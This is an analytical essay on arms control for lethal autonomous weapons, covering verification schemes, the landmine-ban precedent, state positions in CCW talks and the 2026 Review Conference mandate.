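Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, agrees that inspectors could almost never confirm in advance that a weapon cannot attack by itself. Armies would consider a software inspection too intrusive, and they could upload a different version after the inspectors left.

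*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. The paper says AI has no comparable test, and that methods for examining the inside of a neural network are not mature enough to settle a dispute.

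A treaty without verification would not be unusual. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States created 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s but none in the 2000s.

States sometimes comply with weapons bans that have no formal verification. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which states regularly respect. But according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the biological weapons treaty also lacks formal verification, and states have notoriously violated it. The chemical weapons treaty allows inspections on demand, but nobody has ever carried one out. States are probably most likely to follow a rule without inspections when breaking it brings little advantage, but armies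 expect large advantages from autonomous weapons.

### Sealing the evidence

Altmann's answer is to check attacks afterwards, using a scheme that Gubrud and Altmann first sketched in 2013:

1. During an attack, the army records what the operator saw, the commands given, and the identities of the operator and commander. The weapon separately records when it fired.
2. A computer converts each record into a short code called a hash. Changing a single bit of the record would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
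3. Devices with publicly known designs, called "glass boxes", store the hashes with the time. The operator's console also sends its code to the weapon, to show that the two were in contact.
4. An international organisation collects the hashes but not the records.
5. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the organisation requests some of the original records and checks that they still produce the same hashes.

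The army can keep its secrets during the war but cannot alter its records afterwards without being detected. Altmann would let inspectors choose which attacks to check, either at random or because something looked suspicious. Random checks could be quite effective. If 2% of a large number of recorded attacks lacked a human command, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the share were 0.5%, the probability would fall to 39%, and a sample of about 300 would raise it to 78%.

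These figures hold only if every attack leaves an accurate record. An army could keep some weapons outside the system or feed the recorder false information, and Altmann says researchers still need to study cheating systematically. For weapons that destroy themselves, Altmann proposes sending their data to the control station just before the attack, but jamming would block the transmission.

The scheme also suits a different treaty from the one the Campaign proposes. Altmann wants a person to control every attack by an uncrewed weapon, with exceptions for close-in defences, so a command before each shot is evidence of compliance. The Campaign would allow a munition to search for vehicles and strike without another command. Inspectors under its treaty would need to know what the user understood, which limits the user set and how old the information was. Armies could seal records of this in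 the same way, as the following table shows.

| Treaty element | Evidence that could reveal a breach | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on targeting people | A firing mode for people in a captured weapon | Whether an army can add the mode to its other weapons |
| Ban on profiles that change without approval | A recovered weapon whose software differs from the registered version | What happened inside weapons that destroyed themselves |
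| Duty to understand the weapon | Missing tests or training records | What the user actually understood |
| Duty to evaluate the context | Old reconnaissance footage in the sealed record | Whether the user examined recent footage properly |
| Limits on time and area | A strike outside the sealed limits | Whether the limits were strict enough |

A human command can also be poor evidence of human judgement. On 28 February 2026, an American Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths, more than 110 of them children. Wan and colleagues cite an investigation that found the likely cause was outdated data in the Maven targeting system, which still classified the school as a military compound. If a person approved that strike, a sealed record would have confirmed the approval, but it would have helped to explain the mistake only if it had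 also included the age of the data.

### Wreckage, witnesses and scores

Investigators could also look for evidence without an army's cooperation. Kallenborn suggests watching for reactions too fast for a human, or for hundreds of drones adapting together to events. Both Russia and Ukraine have fielded more than a million drones, many of which the enemy recovers. The recovered drones' flight logs, video and components may show how they worked, unless encryption or a self-destruct device prevents it.

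Kallenborn treats the lack of a radio receiver as strong evidence that a drone operated autonomously, and the lack of an AI chip as strong evidence that it could not have done so. Neither inference works well under the Campaign's definition. A drone without a receiver might fly to coordinates that a person chose, and a munition that homes in on radar signals needs no AI chip.

A whistleblower inside an army or company could report that operators approve every target without looking, which investigators would find difficult to learn from wreckage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers whistleblower programmes a likely key part of verification, and also discusses saved logs and code reviews that keep the code private. It focuses mainly on large AI systems, and warns that some of these tools depend on AI that can withstand deliberate deception.

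*The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes six standard measures of the quality of human control, which governments could use to verify compliance with a treaty. Common scores could reveal when an army's control is deteriorating. But researchers have not yet calibrated the measures against real performance, so no one knows what score would indicate adequate control. The paper also recommends that militaries tell civilian overseers about incidents and what they have corrected, even if the technical details stay classified.

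*Law at the Speed of AI* goes further and proposes turning rules of engagement and mission plans into instructions that a machine checks before each use of force. Each designated officer could have a separate legal check, and all of them could be required to return "allow" before the system uses force. A record would show which rules applied and who approved them. The paper says this applies the commander's judgement to each engagement at the system's speed, but the commander would have made that judgement beforehand, without seeing the target. Campaigners already object to target profiles for this reason.

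### Stigma outside the treaty

Campaigners also reply that a treaty can restrain states that never join it, because a clear ban makes a weapon disreputable and so makes it politically harder to make, sell or use. Stop Killer Robots notes that many states joined earlier weapons treaties after they took effect, including some that may not have taken part at the outset.

Their best evidence comes from landmines. Landmine Monitor found in 2020 that most of the 33 countries outside the Mine Ban Treaty still followed its key provisions. Landmine Monitor (2021) documented new use of mines by government forces in only one country, Myanmar. Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the treaty with a fall in production and a virtual end to transfers.

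This is decent evidence of a norm, but it does not separate the treaty's effect from other causes. Some of the countries may have had no war in which they wanted to lay mines. According to Landmine Monitor (2025), the United States broke a 32-year moratorium on exporting mines when it sent them to Ukraine in 2024. The moratorium began in 1992, five years before states adopted the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused it but may have helped sustain it.

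The norm against landmines has weakened as governments have felt more threatened. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025, with Finland and Poland due to follow in early 2026. All five cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine announced that it would suspend the treaty, but Humanity and Inclusion's *Civilian Casualties Remain Alarmingly High as Use of Landmines Spreads* points out that the treaty does not allow suspension during an international conflict. Mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

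The Mine Ban Treaty had 166 members before the withdrawals, including two that joined in 2025, so these setbacks don't show that stigma is useless. But they suggest that it works least well on governments that expect to fight a stronger neighbour, and those governments have some of the best reasons to want autonomous weapons.

Stigma also needs something people can recognise. A journalist can photograph a mine in a field or a sentry gun on a border, but not an officer's failure to check a road before launching a munition. Public pressure could therefore support the ban on weapons that target people much more easily than it could support the positive obligations, which would depend heavily on the records armies agree to keep.

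## How far governments have accepted the proposals

The expert group met in September 2020 for the first time since the Campaign had published its treaty elements. Human Rights Watch and Article 36 each searched what governments had said and written that year for support for the elements. Both organizations were measuring support for their own proposals, so their counting methods matter.

### What states said in 2020

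Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021), written with the Harvard clinic, covers the speeches at a CCW meeting. Delegates from 56 of the CCW's 125 members attended, in person or online, and 46 states spoke. *‘Autonomous’ weapons* (Minor, 2020), a commentary for Article 36, draws mainly on 30 written papers that states had submitted.

| Element | Speeches (46 states) | Written papers (30) |
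|---|---|---|
| Human control | At least 30 used the term, 16 of them with "meaningful" | General agreement that states must work out how much control is necessary |
| Not targeting people | At least 13 objected to using the weapons against people | Several opposed machines making life-and-death decisions |
| Understanding the weapon | At least 12 | Several |
| Predictability | "A large number" | More than 10 |
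| Limits on time and area | Several, according to the meeting's chair | At least 14 |
| Supervision, recall or self-destruction | Wide support | At least 14 |

Governments were evidently discussing the same problems as the campaigners, often in the same words, but the counts are much weaker evidence that they wanted a treaty containing these elements. Human Rights Watch included a state among the 16 if it referred to "meaningful human control" as a term that "they or others embraced", so a state would count even if its delegate merely noted that others had embraced the term. Japan, one of the 16, later co-sponsored a rival proposal. Turkey, one of the 13 that objected to using the weapons against people, told the expert group in September 2026 that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument.

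Human Rights Watch also treated a call for meaningful human control as implicit support for banning weapons that lack it, because it considers the two "effectively equivalent". But a state can require its soldiers to control a weapon without agreeing that nobody may build it. A majority of CCW members may have agreed on the need for a new treaty, as the paper concluded, but the speeches could not establish this because fewer than half of the members attended. Minor was more careful, warning in an endnote that citing a state did not mean that the state supported Article 36's proposals in any way.

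The Campaign called for control over the use of force, but most states that addressed the question wanted control over weapons systems. China wanted a binding instrument to regulate the weapons and suggested the protocol on blinding lasers as a model. The United States could imagine some limits on use but opposed a binding instrument. Russia stayed away from the meeting and later insisted that it had "no official status" because some delegates had joined remotely.

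### The Red Cross, the 70 states and the rival proposal

In May 2021 the Red Cross called for new legally binding rules and made three recommendations:

1. States should ban unpredictable autonomous weapons systems, meaning those designed or used in such a way that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects.
2. States should ban autonomous weapons systems designed or used to apply force against persons.
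3. States should regulate all the others through a combination of four measures: limits on the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature; limits on duration, area and scale of use, so that people can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack; limits on the situations of use, for example to places without civilians or civilian objects; and requirements for human–machine interaction that ensure effective supervision and timely intervention and deactivation.

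The Red Cross proposal has nearly the same structure as the Campaign's, with two bans and a set of obligations. It is closer to Article 36's version because it has no separate general duty, and its examples of limits on targets and situations are stricter than any the campaigners had proposed. The Red Cross does not belong to the Campaign, and governments have long accepted it as an authority on the law of war. Its support therefore probably made the ban on targeting people harder to dismiss as an activists' demand.

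By October 2022, 70 states had backed a combination of bans and regulations in a joint statement to the UN General Assembly. The statement called for internationally agreed "rules and limits", wording that a state could support without wanting a treaty.

The United States led a competing effort. In March 2022 it joined Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom in proposing non-binding principles and good practices. The group later rewrote these as draft articles. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists Australia, Canada, Estonia and Japan among the sponsors of the 2024 version, whose title includes the phrase "prohibitions and other regulatory measures on the basis of international humanitarian law".

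That title shows that even states that did not want new law were now using the campaigners' division of weapons into those to prohibit and those to regulate. However, their prohibitions would restate what the law of war already forbids. The remaining disputes were about whether the bans should go further than existing law and whether the resulting rules should be binding.

### The 2026 text, element by element

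The expert group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, published a new version of the rolling text in June 2026 and a draft final report in July, according to UNODA. The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September. The table compares these texts with the campaigners' elements. It relies mainly on the ICRC's paragraph-by-paragraph assessment of the July draft and on what In den Bosch and the delegates said on the record in September.

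| Campaigners' element | June text and July draft | September report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad scope | Weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without a person intervening | Same idea, with capability as the test and an exception for specific groups of targets | Mostly adopted |
| General duty to keep meaningful human control | Human judgement and control, with specific measures | Control and human judgement, to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict | Softened |
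| Ban on weapons that nobody can control | Ban on use where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | Prohibitions related to existing law | Softened |
| Ban on targeting people | None | None in the chair's summary | Left out |
| Understanding | Explainable operation | People must be able to understand the use and expected effects in different circumstances | Adopted in general terms |
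| Predictability and reliability | Required, with realistic testing | Measures to reduce risk throughout the weapon's life | Largely adopted in the draft |
| Limits on time and area | Part of the measures on control, without the earlier limit to objects military by nature | A measure on mission parameters | Softened |

Campaigners did best on scope. Before the group adopted the report, In den Bosch stated that the group understood the definition to depend on what a system is capable of doing, according to a United Nations transcript. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. The definition would therefore cover a sentry gun with an automatic mode that its crew never uses, and a manufacturer could not avoid it by giving the gun a second purpose. The name still contains the word "lethal", which the Campaign had wanted to drop.

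The definition excludes attacks on a "specific group of targets", meaning a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified. In den Bosch gave the example of a particular formation. A munition that searches for tanks in general falls within the definition, while one that a commander sends against a particular column of tanks apparently does not. Moyes had made a similar exception in 2019 for a drone that homes in on one object its pilot picked. A column is less clearly defined than a single object, because other vehicles can join it after the commander has identified it. The munition would also still select which vehicles to hit.

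The general duty no longer includes the word "meaningful". Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in March the draft used the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control", and UNODA lists a side event for the September session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. This is probably a small loss, because Article 36 had always called "meaningful human control" a placeholder. It matters more that the report ties control to compliance with the law of armed conflict. The Campaign wanted a duty that would also apply to the police and protect moral judgement as well as legal compliance.

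The July wording keeps the ban on uncontrollable weapons as a rule about use. The Red Cross values this wording because, together with the requirements on predictability, it puts the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. The rule makes the law clearer for commanders, but unlike the Campaign's proposed ban, it does not stop anyone from developing or producing the weapons.

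The ban on targeting people is missing from the text. In August the Red Cross asked delegates to add a paragraph prohibiting the development and use of systems triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. In den Bosch's summary of the final report mentions no such prohibition. The drafters had also removed a provision, still present in December 2025, that would have limited the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature. People are not objects, so this provision would arguably have prohibited much of what the missing ban would have. The Red Cross thought the two omissions together "significantly undermine" the text.

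Governments were more willing to accept the positive obligations. The July draft required testing in realistic and varied environments, and the functions that identify, select and engage targets were to be adequately predictable and reliable. According to In den Bosch, the measures in the final report are based on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. This requirement is close to what Docherty and Moyes had asked for in 2019, but it does not specify how much understanding is enough.

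### What consensus on the text was worth

Austria, one of the strongest supporters of a treaty, was disappointed with the final version. The following week, according to the United Nations transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Austria still considered the report a solid basis for negotiating a protocol.

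Turkey joined the consensus only after recording how it read the text. It reads "must" in the report as describing obligations that a state already has, and it does not accept that the passages reflect customary law that binds everyone. It also said that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. The Campaign would object to the claim about legal standards but hardly to the one about constant control, since its own proposal allows a munition to search for vehicles unsupervised. Turkey also said that a weapon may act autonomously within mission parameters a person has authorised. This is compatible with the Campaign's current policy, which opposes changes to those parameters without human approval.

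The group recommended that the CCW's Review Conference in November endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Governments had therefore agreed only that the elements fairly described what they could all accept.

Support for turning the text into law had grown quickly, however. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from the Campaign's monitoring project, reports that in September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states had taken that position. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members among them, just over half of the CCW's membership. These states, and the Red Cross, were prepared to start negotiating from a text without the ban on targeting people and try to add it during the negotiations. This was risky,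 because the states that had kept the ban out would also be taking part.

### The opponents' reasons

Russia set out its position at a preparatory meeting in September. It holds that existing international law, including humanitarian law, applies fully to weapons that use AI, and it sees no convincing argument for preventive restrictions or bans. It believes autonomous weapons have large advantages and can reduce the kinds of harm that humanitarian law seeks to limit. It agrees that human control is important for complying with the law but thinks each state should decide the form of that control.

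Russia and the campaigners disagree most on the last point. Both say humans must stay in control, but if each government defines control for itself, no government can say that another has failed to maintain it.

The United States also argues that existing law is sufficient, as Al-Monitor reported in March. In den Bosch said the other side worries about gaps in accountability, because humanitarian law binds states and individuals, not machines.

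Turkey's reasons were more specific. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I and did not want to take on the protocol's obligations by agreeing to a text about weapons. It also wanted to protect legitimate research and industry, and to rule out any duty to share source code or training data. Turkey makes drones, so it has a clear commercial interest, but its legal concern is fair. That concern is a good reason to draft carefully but a weak argument against a treaty, since Turkey could decline to join one.

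Britain's and China's positions were less clear, because neither said at the preparatory meeting whether the result should be binding. The British delegate warmly welcomed the report and wanted a new mandate with broad support that would preserve the consensus. China wanted the CCW to keep developing rules and to reach a "mutually acceptable" mandate.

### Whether to leave the CCW

In *Areas of Alignment* (2021), Human Rights Watch said CCW members should either adopt a mandate at that December's Review Conference to negotiate a treaty or negotiate one elsewhere. They did neither. In November 2022, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic argued in *An Agenda for Action* for negotiating outside the CCW, and described two ways to do it. Willing states could run an independent process, as they had for landmines and cluster munitions, or negotiate through the General Assembly, which had produced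 the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

The main argument for moving negotiations out of the CCW was that its consensus rule gives every member a veto. Under either alternative, a determined majority could adopt a text, set its own deadline and keep strong provisions that one or two governments disliked. The ban on targeting people, for example, would need only enough votes rather than the acquiescence of every CCW member. The General Assembly also includes all UN members, many of which do not belong to the CCW, and it could more easily deal with policing, which is outside a convention on the conduct of war.

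Russia told the September meeting that discussing the weapons in other forums would be "counterproductive". Britain called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the work and stressed the need for legal, military and technical expertise. In den Bosch thought the consensus on the report was evidence of the framework's value. That view has some merit, because Russia, the United States and Israel would probably not have spent three years going through definitions line by line in a process they expected to produce a ban. But Russia can block any decision in the CCW, which helps explain its enthusiasm for that forum.

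States in favour of a treaty have used the General Assembly but have not moved the negotiations there. Since 2023, its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted every year on a resolution about autonomous weapons. The resolution received 164 votes in favour in 2023, 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025 and, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 in October 2026. Russia voted against it in each of the first three years. The United States voted for it in 2023 and 2024 and against it in 2025.

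Support in these votes has been high from the start and has hardly changed, so they are poor evidence of growing agreement. They also overstate the demand for a treaty, because the resolutions are not binding and roughly 60 more states voted for the 2026 one than supported binding rules in Geneva a month later. The resolutions did give the subject an audience outside the CCW. Under the 2024 resolution, for example, states held consultations at which the chair briefed governments on the rolling text. He was careful to stay within his mandate. In Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, he noted that the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross wanted a binding instrument, and called this "something that goes beyond our present mandate".

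### The November 2026 Review Conference

CCW members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what would follow the expert group's report. The Red Cross had asked them to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027. A few days before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failing to act decisively would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

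A clear majority supported a legally binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters at the midpoint of the conference, and the Reuters report *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) put the number at around 100. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Some of the 98 may not belong to the CCW, but if the share of members among them was about the same as in the August count, about 90 of the CCW's 128 members wanted binding rules. That is slightly more than the 86 needed for the two-thirds majority that Rosert recommends, but the size of the majority made no difference under the consensus rule.

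Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and negotiators then argued for hours over a few words. They finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, announced that members had agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons systems over the next two years. The members left open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

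AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate". This is less of a defeat for the treaty's supporters than it sounds, because the General Assembly also used "elaborate" in 2019 when it set up the committee that wrote the UN convention on cybercrime. That mandate, however, said the committee would produce a convention, whereas supporters in Geneva failed to get the phrase "legally binding".

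The mandate is still a step beyond the earlier ones. In 2019, members asked the expert group only to work on a "framework", and in 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Now they have agreed to produce the instrument. At this rate, they will soon have to decide its nature, including whether states will sign it.

Thoeni also told AFP that the work should cover which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which lawful weapons states can regulate. The president therefore endorses the two-tier approach but ties its first tier to existing law. If negotiators accept this, they will find it hard to add a ban on weapons that target people, because even the campaigners defend that ban as a moral and precautionary rule.

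Thoeni called the agreement a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Farge that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The Campaign, whose members include Article 36, called the mandate "watered-down" and said it did not set out a clear path to a binding instrument. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said delay put civilians at risk while armies were already using the technology. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch also called the outcome disappointing. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

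These criticisms accurately describe what the conference decided. Whether the mandate was worth accepting depends on the alternative. If supporters had refused it, they could have started an independent process at once, with perhaps 100 states and no veto, but without the main producers of the weapons. Farge reports that some observers and former military officials think states should now be prepared to consider a process outside the CCW. The end of the two-year mandate is an obvious time to do so, but nobody is likely to start one before then, which benefits opponents.

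In 2020, Minor suggested that, whether or not the CCW reached consensus, the important thing was for like-minded states to develop the substance of the rules together. By that standard the talks have done fairly well, because a group of willing states could take the 2026 text, restore what negotiators removed for the sake of consensus, and have most of a treaty.

### Did the campaigners cause the convergence?

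It is fairly certain that governments moved towards the campaigners' structure between 2019 and 2026, but much less certain that the campaigners caused this. In a 2021 paper, Human Rights Watch says that states' positions "parallel", "echo" and "align with" the proposals, but the positions would also be similar if states and campaigners had drawn on the same sources.

Campaigners and governments drew on some of the same sources. The law of war already requires attackers to distinguish between targets and limit the effects of their attacks, so any lawyer who starts from it is likely to arrive at predictability, understanding, and limits on time and area. Armies already have to manage uncertainty with older sensor-based weapons, and Minor noted that some states thought principles of control might draw on that practice. Governments also influenced the campaigners, who had built their list of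 the components of control partly from governments' statements. In den Bosch described the first rolling text as a synthesis of the states' proposals and positions.

What governments accepted fits this explanation fairly well. They took up the elements that overlap with existing law and left out or weakened those that go beyond it. If campaigners had been the main cause, their most distinctive idea, the ban on targeting people, would probably have done better.

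The vocabulary of the debate is more direct evidence of influence. Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" in April 2013, before states began discussing the issue at the CCW, and seven years later at least 16 states were using the phrase. It does not appear in the law of war, so delegates must have taken it from elsewhere, most likely from Article 36. The Red Cross's proposed ban of August 2026 uses the term "target profile", which Moyes had promoted since 2019. Governments may adopt ideas along with the words, but the expert group's text no longer includes "meaningful", and Russia endorses human control without accepting any of the duties the campaigners attach to it.

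The wording on predictability is the best single case where campaigners seem to have influenced the text. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots objected when the requirement for effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable was removed, and the drafters restored it within months. The timing is decent evidence that the campaigners helped, but the Red Cross and several governments cared about the same qualities and could have secured the change without the campaigners. Testimony from the drafters would strengthen the case.

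Campaigners probably had more influence on the agenda than on the text. A coalition began demanding a ban in 2013, tracked every government's position and gave delegates draft language, which made it harder for states to drop the subject. Published counts of states don't show why particular governments changed their minds, so testing this claim would require interviews with diplomats or internal records.
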